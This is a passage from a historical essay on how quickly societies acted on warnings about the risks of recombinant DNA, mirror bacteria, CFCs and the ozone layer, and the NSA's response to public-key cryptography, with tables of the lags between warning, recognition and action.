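Physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory, had four levels, from good ordinary practice (P1) to airtight rooms with filtered air (P4). Biological containment relies on organisms that die if they get out. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, for example, bred a K12 strain that could not build its cell wall without a chemical that the laboratory had to supply. For strains of this grade, NIH wanted no more than one cell in 100 million to survive outside. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so spilling one could still leave 10,000 survivors. The riskier experiments therefore also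 needed good physical containment.

NIH made the guidelines a condition of its funding, and other laboratories followed them voluntarily. Russell (1984) studied 32 countries for the thesis *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* and found that many governments borrowed and adapted the American and British safeguards.

| Step | Date | Time since Pollack's objection |
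|---|---|---|
| Berg drops the experiment | Early 1972 | About half a year |
| Gordon Conference vote | June 1973 | About 2 years |
| Call for a moratorium | July 1974 | About 3 years |
| NIH advisory committee | October 1974 | A little over 3 years |
| NIH interim rules | February 1975 | About 3½ years |
| NIH guidelines | June 1976 | About 5 years |

If NIH's advisory committee counts as official recognition, the recognition lag was a little over three years and the action lag was 20 months, or less than five months if measured to the interim rules. Recognition could arguably be dated to late 1972, when an NIH institute agreed that one of its virologists, Andrew Lewis, should limit who received his hybrids of SV40 and a human virus, but those hybrids were not products of the new technique.

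The total lag was about five years, a tenth of that for lead in petrol. Even this figure understates how well the critics of recombinant DNA did, because Pollack objected two years before most laboratories could do the work. The full guidelines came only three years after Boyer's talk.

### What later experiments found

Better evidence made the guidelines much easier to relax. In 1975 two British groups reported that when volunteers swallowed E. coli K12, the bacteria disappeared from their guts within about a week. This supported the belief that escaped K12 would not settle in people.

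Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at NIH then tested something very close to Berg's original experiment. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, because a tiny dose infects a mouse and antibodies make the infection easy to detect. Working in a maximum-containment laboratory, they put the virus's DNA into weakened K12. None of the mice fed the live bacteria became infected. Some of the purified recombinant DNA infected mice when the researchers injected it, though far less readily than the virus itself, and critics emphasised that result. The experiment is good evidence about tumour viruses in K12, but only weak evidence about other genes in other hosts.

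Berg also appealed to experience in a revision of his 1974 letter, which he drafted in February 1978 but never published. It stated that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm to people or the environment. That record can rule out only fairly common accidents. If each study had a probability *p* of causing visible harm, the chance of seeing none in 250 independent studies would be (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1.2 per cent. The record is therefore compatible with a risk of one in a thousand per study, which would be far too high if the harm were an epidemic. It also comes from laboratories that were taking precautions.

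The stronger reassurance came from learning how the organisms worked. Biologists learned that K12 could not settle in the gut. They also found that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the laboratory's combinations were less novel than they had seemed in 1975. NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, especially for work with *E. coli*, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. In 2015, Grace wrote that the guidelines placed few constraints on research.

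### False alarm, insurance or self-protection

By 1977 Watson was calling the recombinant DNA controversy "hopelessly overblown". He was close to right about the original worry, since gut bacteria carrying a tumour virus now look very unlikely to cause an epidemic of cancer. But calling the episode a false alarm also requires high confidence that the danger did not exist, and recombinant DNA covers far more than Berg's experiment. For example, someone could use it to deliberately make a dangerous microbe more harmful. In 1984 Russell wrote only that people by then saw the risks as "somewhat less than originally conceived".

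The moratorium has the strongest claim to being sensible insurance. It lasted seven months, covered a limited class of experiments and gave people time to think about a risk that nobody could then estimate. A side benefit was better physical safety in laboratories, at a time when some biologists still sucked up liquids by mouth. Berg and the geneticist George Church later named this as one of Asilomar's most important results. The 1976 guidelines were more of a burden because they slowed research for years, but NIH loosened them as evidence came in, and Boyer's company, Genentech, still went public in October 1980.

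Some of the scientists also wanted to avoid legislation. Distillations describes Asilomar as their chance to show that they could regulate themselves, and by 1977 Berg was openly fighting bills to control the research. This motive cannot explain how the affair began, because Pollack objected and Berg gave up his experiment before politicians took any interest. Peterson adds that by 1973 the scientists broadly agreed that they would keep the public's confidence only by accepting some government rules.

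Asilomar had mixed results as a way of avoiding legislation, because press reports of the meeting drew in politicians. On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. The council soon imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony. Cambridge then passed the first American law on recombinant DNA, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes*. Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978, but none became law.

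The recombinant DNA pause is best seen as a precaution that sacrificed little and guarded against a danger that turned out to be mostly absent. The scientists' wish to avoid legislation influenced how they defended their arrangement more than why they made it.

### What Asilomar left out

The organizers excluded two subjects from the meeting: the genetic engineering of people and biological weapons. Alex Capron, one of the lawyers, told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks against the benefits because this was "a social decision". The organizers had a practical reason to keep the agenda narrow, because four days were barely enough to cover laboratory safety.

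Weapons were the more serious omission. Peterson explains that fear of biological warfare was fading in the early 1970s because the United States and the Soviet Union were making progress on a ban. Both signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it came into force a month after Asilomar, which Soviet scientists attended. Meanwhile, the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that hid a very large weapons programme. Two senior officials, Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, defected in 1989 and 1992 and described efforts to engineer antibiotic-resistant germs. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that Russia had inherited an illegal programme.

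It is less clear how much genetic engineering added to the danger. In a later statement cited by Grace, David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organizers, said that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones. Either way, NIH's guidelines could not have helped, because they depended on NIH funding, which a government with a secret weapons laboratory does not need. The Biological Weapons Convention also had no inspections that might have found such a laboratory.

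### Mirror life

Fifty years later biologists again asked one another to hold back, this time from creating mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living cells could come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Evolution cannot flip all of a cell's molecules at once, so a mirror bacterium could not evolve from ordinary life, and someone would have to build it.

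The first warning came in 1992, when scientists wrote in *Science* that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life" and that their makers should consider this before starting (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). The warning had little effect. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that Church and Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, presented mirror life as a contained system that would not interact with other life. They saw the isolation that had worried the 1992 writers as a safety feature. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to researchers who wanted to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells.

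The reassessment of mirror life's risks began partly outside the field. Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, traces it to someone in the biosecurity group at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt in 2019 to study such risks. By 2024, many of the researchers who had discussed building mirror bacteria at a 2019 National Science Foundation meeting had changed their minds.

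In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 other scientists published their warning, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, in *Science*. They wrote that most of them had begun as sceptics and that some had had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

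### The argument about immunity

Immune systems recognize many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and reversed molecules would not fit properly. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally prepares a protein for display to immune cells, and did not reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply until they killed their host. They would not need to be adapted to people, so they might also infect animals and plants.

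Mirror bacteria would not necessarily starve in a world of left-handed protein, because some nutrients have no handedness and *E. coli* can grow on those alone. Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect mirror cells, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues therefore feared an organism that grew poorly but had few enemies. They doubted that antibiotics or resistant crops could stop it, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

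Other scientists dispute parts of this. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, said in BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also said that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells, but computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggest that few existing antibiotics would. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage".

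Researchers can test some of these claims without building a mirror cell. *Microbial Primer* describes growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, which by symmetry is equivalent to growing mirror bacteria on ordinary nutrients. If the ordinary bacteria grow badly and do not adapt, Ellington's argument becomes stronger. Biologists can also measure how immune cells react to individual mirror molecules. No such test can reproduce a whole infection, so the evidence is likely to remain weaker than what the polyoma experiment provided for recombinant DNA.

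### The response by late 2026

In February 2025 scientists marked Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary with a meeting called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. Participants signed an entreaty, which Ireland quotes, asking that nobody make mirror life until there is strong evidence that the dangers would be modest. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build it, whereas the organizers in 1975 let most experiments go ahead under precautions while the evidence was still missing.

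Several American funders have since said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's public research funder, was more cautious and added mirror biology to its guidance on research with a risk of misuse in October 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but Ireland found no sign of one in February 2026. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. Two scientists who co-wrote the *Science* warning said in Think Global Health that they believed all work aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped.

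People agree less about the steps that lead to a mirror cell. Mirror proteins may make long-lasting drugs, and hardly anyone wants to ban them. The dispute is about the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that assembles a cell's proteins. It would make useful molecules easier to produce, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. At a workshop in September 2025, recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), Ellington suggested that the mirror ribosome might be a red line, though he had earlier thought the alarm premature. Other participants said that significant evidence about the threat was missing and that it was too early to settle on measures to reduce it.

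### How far the pattern repeats

Within weeks of the call, the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), a briefing for American legislators, compared it with the 1970s moratorium. The comparison is fair, because in both cases scientists in the field gave up work they had wanted to do after people from neighbouring fields prompted them. They were persuaded by an argument, before anyone had been harmed.

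Scientists gave up much less in 2024, however. Biologists in 1974 stopped experiments they could have done that week, with a technique they expected to transform their science. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the mirror life warning, points out that mirror bacteria are "not very useful, but very dangerous", whereas mirror molecules are the reverse. Scientists' agreement to give up something of little use is weaker evidence that they would give up something valuable.

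The remedies also differ. The scientists at Asilomar recommended containment, with rules that NIH could loosen as experience accumulated. Adamala and colleagues reject containment because laboratories have accidents and anyone who obtained a weakened mirror bacterium could remove its safeguards fairly easily. They also considered deliberate misuse, which the Asilomar participants had left out. But a ban gives researchers little opportunity to learn from experience, so if the danger is imaginary, they could take a long time to find out.

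On the five dates, recognition of mirror life looks either very slow or quite fast. British guidance in October 2025, if it counts as official recognition, came 33 years after the first warning but only ten months after the second. Lock-in would come with the release of a mirror bacterium that could survive in the wild. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that mirror life could be created in ten to 30 years. But Church told an interviewer, in a remark quoted in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, that a sufficiently mischievous person could "start with what we've already published".

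Binding action could still come well in time, but refusing grants does not bind privately funded researchers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for regulation. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States begin work on laws and treaties in parallel, because those take the longest.

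## The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had been on sale for about forty years when two chemists worked out that the gases might damage the ozone layer. Factories made about 800,000 tonnes of the two main kinds in 1972, chiefly for spray cans and refrigerators. Protecting the ozone layer meant restricting a useful, non-toxic product that companies sold all over the world. Scientists could not do this just by pausing their own work, the way the biologists did in 1974.

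Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. About 90 per cent of it is in the stratosphere, more than ten kilometres up, according to IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025). Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported a rule of thumb that a 5 per cent loss of ozone lets 10 per cent more of this ultraviolet light reach the ground.

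Americans first argued about the ozone layer in the early 1970s, while considering a fleet of supersonic airliners, according to *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*. Attention moved to spray cans a few years later.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, published their warning in *Nature* on 28 June 1974. CFCs are safe to handle because they react with almost nothing, but for the same reason they last a long time. Rain does not wash them out, and the sunlight near the ground cannot break them up. They drift upwards until, at heights of 20 to 40 kilometres, harsher ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

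Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Two reactions involving chlorine together turn an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, which makes it a catalyst. A single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, which even *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical article in *Reason* magazine, accepted. The cycle stops when the chlorine takes a hydrogen atom from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, but other reactions can set the chlorine free again.

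Molina and Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbon production at the 1972 rate would eventually release about 50 million chlorine atoms a second above every square centimetre of the earth. Researchers had already estimated that nitric oxide released at the same rate by high-flying aircraft would reduce total ozone by 6 per cent. Chlorine can destroy ozone considerably faster than nitric oxide does.

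The calculation also showed how slowly the problem would develop. If production stays constant, the amount of a gas in the air levels off when losses match production, at roughly one year's production multiplied by the gas's lifetime in years. Molina and Rowland put the lifetimes at 40 to 150 years, and in 1974 the air held about five years' worth of production. The gases would build up to between 8 and 30 times that level, which Molina and Rowland rounded to 10 to 30 times. Halving production would halve the final level, but it would still be several times higher than in 1974. They added that the damage would keep growing for some time after people cut emissions, because gas already released would still be rising toward the stratosphere.

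Their calculations covered only reactions between gases, and they acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how chlorine might react on particles in the stratosphere.

### Forecasts that rose and then fell

The American government relied on the National Academy of Sciences to check the theory. The Academy made four estimates of the share of the world's ozone that CFCs would eventually destroy if people kept releasing them at a constant rate.

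| Academy report | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates changed because laboratories kept remeasuring the speeds of the reactions. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported that half of the 16.5 per cent loss would come within 30 years, and that a British government report had described such figures as being of doubtful significance. A UNEP committee that met in November 1979 estimated that the eventual loss would be about 15 per cent and that 2 per cent had already gone, too little to detect. By 1984, Reason notes, the Academy thought that total ozone might even increase. This is compatible with the 2–4 per cent loss in the last line of the table, because that figure is for CFCs alone, and other gases that people release, such as methane, increase ozone.

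These losses would have been hard to detect. The second of Molina and Rowland's reactions needs free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful only high in the atmosphere, so modellers expected the clearest damage near 40 kilometres, where there is little ozone to lose. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, give the expected fall in total ozone as about 1 per cent a decade. Natural variation in ozone and drift in the instruments were so large that scientists did not expect to detect such a change for ten years or more.

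Many of the models also described a single column of air at 30 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Cairo, and people often took the results to apply everywhere. An appendix to the 1982 National Academies report criticized research for focusing too narrowly on total ozone and neglecting how ozone might shift between heights and latitudes, but nobody seems to have concluded that the poles needed monitoring.

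### The aerosol ban and the lost years

The United States acted while the estimates were still high. According to Rabin's *Ozone Depletion Revisited*, the Academy issued its first findings in 1976–77, a 1977 law required EPA to regulate unreasonable dangers to the ozone layer, and most CFC spray cans were banned in 1978. The ban was fairly easy on manufacturers, who could switch to pumps or to cheap propellants such as butane. Canada and a few Nordic countries also restricted spray cans. The European Community settled for a voluntary limit on production in 1979, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*.

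CFCs were harder to restrict in refrigerators, foams and the cleaning of electronics, because these uses had no ready substitute. In October 1980 EPA proposed to cap total American production of CFCs, but it never issued the rule. Falling estimates of ozone loss made the proposal easy to abandon, since a government could reasonably question imposing costs now to prevent a 3 per cent loss in the next century. Another reason was that Ronald Reagan's administration, which disliked regulation, took office in January 1981, when the Academy's latest estimate was still 16.5 per cent.

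Meanwhile sales recovered, and world production was again growing by several per cent a year, according to an account published by the National Academies. The account lists this growth as one of the main reasons governments became interested in controls again. The forecasts of small ozone losses had assumed constant emissions, so they became less reassuring as production rose.

### How the hole came to light

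The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, since the 1950s. The readings are in Dobson units, each equal to a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick. A normal reading is about 300 units, or three millimetres.

Jonathan Shanklin, a young physicist, joined the Survey in 1977 and began working through a backlog of about ten years of these readings. In Norton's interview *Jon Shanklin* (1999), he recalled that people were worried about spray cans when he was preparing for a public open day. He thought the worry was nonsense and compared recent figures with older ones to reassure the visitors, but the recent October values were lower. Joe Farman, who ran the ozone work, was unimpressed because October values vary from year to year with the timing of the spring warming. The group had been looking for damage in the autumn, when ozone is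 steadiest.

In the southern summer of 1981–82, Shanklin took a new instrument to Halley and ran it beside the old one for two weeks, and their readings agreed. According to his obituary in The Independent, Farman ordered a new instrument because of the low readings, but Shanklin remembered the purchase as mostly routine.

Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, also measured low ozone at Syowa, another Antarctic station, between February 1982 and January 1983, and presented the results at a conference in Greece in 1984. According to a reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's article *What did NASA know?* (2017), people at the conference told Chubachi to check his calibration. He had only one year of special observations, and few people noticed the printed version of his presentation.

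On 10 October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's centre at Wallops Island, Virginia, reporting ozone values of around 200 at Halley Bay. He asked whether satellites could confirm them and whether a Mexican volcano that had erupted the year before might be responsible. Wallops studied ozone with balloons and rockets, while the satellite team was at another NASA centre, in Maryland. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked at the Maryland centre, found no record that anyone passed the question on. Shanklin later said that he had also asked the group that scheduled satellite comparisons, and that "fortunately there was no reply".

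Even a prompt reply could not have settled the matter. The Nimbus-7 satellite was sending back data faster than they could be processed by the team, who did not reach the October 1983 readings until June 1984 (August, according to Schmidt). The software converted measurements of reflected ultraviolet light into ozone amounts by comparing them with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, whose ozone totals ranged from 200 to 650 units. It flagged anything far outside this range as unreliable, and over Antarctica it was now flagging a large share of the data.

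The team suspected a fault in the ageing satellite, ruled that out, and looked for a measurement from the ground. The South Pole station, which they had always trusted, reported about 300 units for the same month, roughly double the satellite's figure. The station's figure was wrong because the operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument, and the station withdrew the data in 1986. Halley's readings would have confirmed the satellite's, but the British had not sent them to the world data centre. In October 1984 the South Pole station sent new readings, which agreed with the satellite's, and in December the NASA team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference planned for the following August in Prague.

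The British were then close to publishing. Shanklin had written an internal paper in November 1984 showing that the October decline was systematic. It convinced Farman, but he still wanted an explanation to accompany the observations, while their colleague Brian Gardiner pressed them to publish quickly. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) appeared in *Nature* on 16 May 1985. It attributed the losses to chlorine, made more destructive by the extreme cold.

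Farman later said that two parties had tried to stop the paper. *Joseph Farman 1930-2013* (Grundmann 2013) quotes him describing a telephone call from ICI, a British maker of CFCs, which had obtained a copy and told him it was not science. Farman agreed that the paper proved nothing but said he would publish it anyway. He also learned that the head of his division had written to the Meteorological Office to argue against publication, because a mistake would be very embarrassing.

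NASA's satellite maps showed in August 1985 that the loss covered the whole continent. Rowland gave one to the *New York Times*, which printed it on 7 November. NASA's later analysis found that the October ozone minimum had dropped by 40 per cent between 1979 and 1985. The forecast decline of 1 per cent a decade would have come to 0.6 per cent in that time. The comparison is a little unfair, because the forecast was for the global average, but no model had predicted a loss like this anywhere.

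### Whether NASA's software threw the hole away

NASA's software flagged ozone readings that seemed impossibly low but kept them, and the team was investigating them well before the British published their paper. Many textbooks say instead that a computer rejected the readings for years, and that nobody knew until the British paper prompted NASA to recheck its archives. Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA, had often told the story that way too.

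Bhartia and McPeters say that their colleagues found the problem within hours of processing the data and analysed it within days. They are defending their own team, and their account is the only evidence for that timing. The December 1984 submission is better evidence, because it predates the British paper by five months and Schmidt added a copy to his article.

Farman was more critical of NASA. In a British Library interview, excerpts of which a reader posted under Schmidt's article, he said that NASA had flagged about 70 per cent of one October's data but "no-one was looking at it". He complained that the agency would spend millions on a satellite and not pay one person to look at its data. But even he thought NASA knew about the hole by around January 1985, so his account does not support the textbook story either.

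His complaint is partly fair. Eight months passed before anyone processed the readings for October 1983, and the decline was already visible in earlier years. Bhartia and McPeters reply that satellites had recorded values of about 200 over Antarctica since 1970, so low values alone were not surprising. The trend was surprising, and Shanklin found it by plotting old measurements against new ones. He suspected that the gap in his processing had helped, because someone who handles each year's data as it arrives has less reason to look back.

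The British share the blame, since the record that would have settled the question was in Cambridge. Schmidt concludes that poor communication between groups delayed the discovery more than excessive trust in software did, and the sequence of events supports him. He also thinks that NASA, the Japanese or the South Pole group would soon have reported the hole if Farman had not. If so, the mistakes delayed the discovery by a year or two at most.

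### Finding the cause

The British paper showed that ozone was disappearing but not why. Some scientists thought that air poor in ozone was welling up from below, and others blamed the eleven-year solar cycle. Farman's group had evidence against both explanations, because winds and temperatures over Halley had hardly changed and the group's record there covered more than one solar cycle. Nimbus-7 had flown for only part of one. The group's evidence that CFCs were responsible was weaker. Shanklin admitted to Norton that the group had adjusted the axes of its best-known graph so that the rise in CFCs matched the fall in ozone.

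In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the missing step, which lay in the gap that Molina and Rowland had pointed out. In the Antarctic winter the stratosphere becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form. Compounds such as hydrogen chloride, which normally hold chlorine in a harmless form, react on the surfaces of cloud particles and release the chlorine. When the sun returns in September, its light splits the chlorine into atoms, which destroy ozone through a cycle in which two ClO molecules combine. This cycle needs no free oxygen atoms, so it works in the lower stratosphere, where most of the ozone is.

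Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica that year, and in August and September 1987 NASA flew aircraft carrying instruments into the ozone hole. The instruments measured low ozone where reactive chlorine was high, a result Schmidt calls definitive. NOAA's *Milestones in the History of Ozone* lists the proof under 1988, when the findings were published.

### From Vienna to Montreal and London

In 1981, UNEP had set up a group to draft an ozone treaty. Twenty countries signed the resulting Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before the British paper appeared. It committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Each side in the negotiations had favored the measure that would cost it least. The United States and its allies had already banned CFCs in spray cans and wanted other countries to do the same, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity,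 which its factories had not yet reached.

The Montreal Protocol, a compromise reached on 16 September 1987, required countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. NASA's aircraft were still flying over Antarctica that week. As the 1974 calculations implied, halving emissions would have slowed the build-up of chlorine but not stopped it.

DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, promised in the 1970s to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. It worked on substitutes for some years but largely gave up around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it resumed the work, and an alliance of American CFC producers and users said it could accept international limits. As late as 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts.

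The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of more than a hundred scientists, reported on 15 March that ozone had already fallen by about 2 or 3 per cent over much of the northern hemisphere since 1969, with larger losses in winter. It blamed CFCs for the Antarctic hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The later steps came quickly. European ministers accepted a complete phase-out in March 1989. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, took this as a sign that people had at last recognized how serious the situation was, and credited "good fortune rather than good judgement". In London in 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. According to WMO (1998), the total of ozone-depleting compounds in the lower atmosphere peaked in about 1994.

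### Did the hole bring about the Protocol?

The European Environment Agency has written that the discovery of the hole triggered the international measures. Pawan Bhartia of the NASA team said in Hansen (2012), *Discovering the ozone hole*, that the discovery "ultimately led to" the Protocol. But in 2018 he and McPeters wrote that plans to phase out the gases had begun before the discovery, and that the discovery arguably did not directly influence the signing.

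The order of events favours the later view. The talks had been going on for four years when the British paper appeared, and the signatories at Vienna had already agreed to keep working towards controls. In 1987 the cause of the hole was still in dispute, so negotiators worked mainly from forecasts of what growing CFC production would do to the whole world. EPA, for example, estimated that if CFC use kept growing, the United States would have up to 40 million cases of skin cancer and 800,000 deaths over 88 years. Bend Bulletin's *Farman discovered hole in ozone layer* reports these figures but attributes them to the ozone hole. A hole over Antarctica could not cause millions of cancers in the United States, and EPA could have made its estimate without knowing about the hole.

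The timing of the compromise suggests otherwise. Governments could not agree on any limits in March 1985, and thirty months later they agreed to cut consumption by half. The chemistry behind the global forecasts had not become much more alarming in between, but everyone had seen a map of the hole. The forecasters had just missed something enormous, which made their forecasts hard to dismiss. Diplomats could find that worrying without proof of what had caused the hole.

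Substitutes also explain part of the change. A new refrigerant would cost more than CFCs, so DuPont could sell it only if a rule kept the cheaper product off the market, and a treaty would bind its foreign competitors too. This gives a commercial reason for the shift of 1986, but it explains March 1988 much less well. The company's interests were the same on the 24th as on the 4th, and the main new development was the panel's report. It seems that substitutes made a phase-out affordable and the evidence determined when DuPont would accept one. By early 1989 fifteen producers were jointly paying for a study of whether the alternatives were safe.

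Without the ozone hole, countries would most likely still have agreed on a treaty, but probably a later or weaker one. The hole's effect on the CFC phase-out is much clearer, since the decisions of 1988 to 1990 followed directly from proof that CFCs had caused the hole.

### The lags, and whether the action was in time

The first warning has an unusually clear date, 28 June 1974. In the United States, official recognition can be dated to August 1977, when Congress told EPA to act, and binding action to 17 March 1978, when the government published the aerosol rule. Internationally, the most natural choice for official recognition is the Vienna Convention. Binding action can be dated either to when countries signed the Protocol or to 1 January 1989, when it took effect.

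| | Recognition lag | Action lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aerosol ban | 3 years 1 month | 7 months | 3 years 8 months |
| Protocol, to signature | 10 years 9 months | 2 years 6 months | 13 years 3 months |
| Protocol, to entry into force | 10 years 9 months | 3 years 9 months | 14 years 6 months |

The American ban came seven years before the British paper and about ten years before the evidence that settled the cause. It was quick partly because it covered only uses that were easy to replace. The treaty took four times as long as the ban to go from warning to effect, but less than a third of the 51 years that lead in petrol took.

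Lock-in has no single date here, because nobody can collect CFCs once they are in the air, and every year of production committed the world to a little more damage. Bhartia told Hansen that there were hints of the Antarctic hole in 1981 and that it was clear by about 1983, so only worldwide cuts in the 1970s could have prevented it. The Protocol came too late for Antarctica but in time for the places where most people live. Ozone over the middle latitudes fell by about 5 per cent between 1970 and 1990, and in the tropics it hardly changed. In NASA's simulations of a world without controls, the United States eventually loses more than half of its ozone.

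The damage is also reversible, though slowly. The treaty's parties commission a scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projects that, if countries keep to the treaty, ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

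## Civilian encryption, broken algorithms and quantum computers

Outside scientists warned governments about the ozone layer, but in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, a government agency raised the alarm and most outside scientists disagreed with it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes for the United States and protects American ones, feared in the late 1970s that anyone would soon be able to send messages it could not read. The agency noticed this threat within about a year but could not prevent it.

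People who rely on a code get a different kind of warning when mathematicians find that it is weaker than it seemed. Users have often taken decades to replace such codes. They are now trying to replace most of the codes that protect the internet before anyone builds a large quantum computer.

### Sharing a secret in public

For most of history, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for example by courier. Armies and embassies could manage this, but strangers could not. A group of 1,000 people would need 499,500 keys for every pair to have its own.

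Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way round the problem in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976). Suppose Alice and Bob agree in public on the numbers 23 and 5. Alice secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the sixth power, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 15, does the same and sends back 19. Alice then raises 19 to the sixth power, Bob raises 8 to the fifteenth, and after dividing by 23 each has a remainder of 2.

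An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but not the 2, which Alice and Bob can use as their key. She could find the key by trial and error because the numbers are so small. If Alice and Bob replace 23 with a suitable 600-digit prime, nobody knows how to find the key in a feasible time on an ordinary computer.

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT followed in 1977 with RSA. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second, private key to decrypt it. The public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who could work out the primes could work out the private key. The private key can also sign a document, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

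British codebreakers had invented public-key cryptography first. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, described the general idea in January 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks worked out what is essentially RSA in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson then found Diffie and Hellman's method. GCHQ kept this work secret until December 1997. Secrecy gave it a lead of less than seven years on the general idea and three and a half on RSA, because outsiders came up with the same ideas independently, as several physicists did with the chain reaction in 1939.

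### The NSA's response

In April 1977, five months after Diffie and Hellman's paper appeared, NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation, which paid for some of the academic research. On 7 July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineers' society that had published the paper. He warned that sharing such work with foreigners might break export laws, which treated encryption as a weapon. Stanford took the warning seriously enough that Hellman gave talks in place of two of his students at a conference that October. The NSA said that Meyer had acted on his own, and a Senate committee accepted this.

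Meanwhile Martin Gardner had described RSA in his *Scientific American* column for August 1977 and invited readers to write to MIT for the full paper. Thousands did. MIT held back the copies while its lawyers studied the export rules, and then mailed them.

The government next tried secrecy orders, which forbid inventors to disclose what is in a patent application. In April 1978 it imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and another on four Seattle inventors of a voice scrambler. Both orders caused an outcry, and the government lifted them within months. In May the Justice Department advised the White House that using the export rules to stop researchers from publishing would violate the constitutional right to free speech.

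Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director since 1977, then appealed to the researchers in public, arguing in an interview with *Science* in 1978 and a speech in January 1979 that open publication could damage American intelligence. He wanted powers over cryptography like those the government had over atomic energy. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, with only Davida dissenting. Authors could ignore the NSA's advice. In 1989 the agency persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose talk Hellman had given. But someone who had received a copy for review passed it on, and it was soon on the internet.

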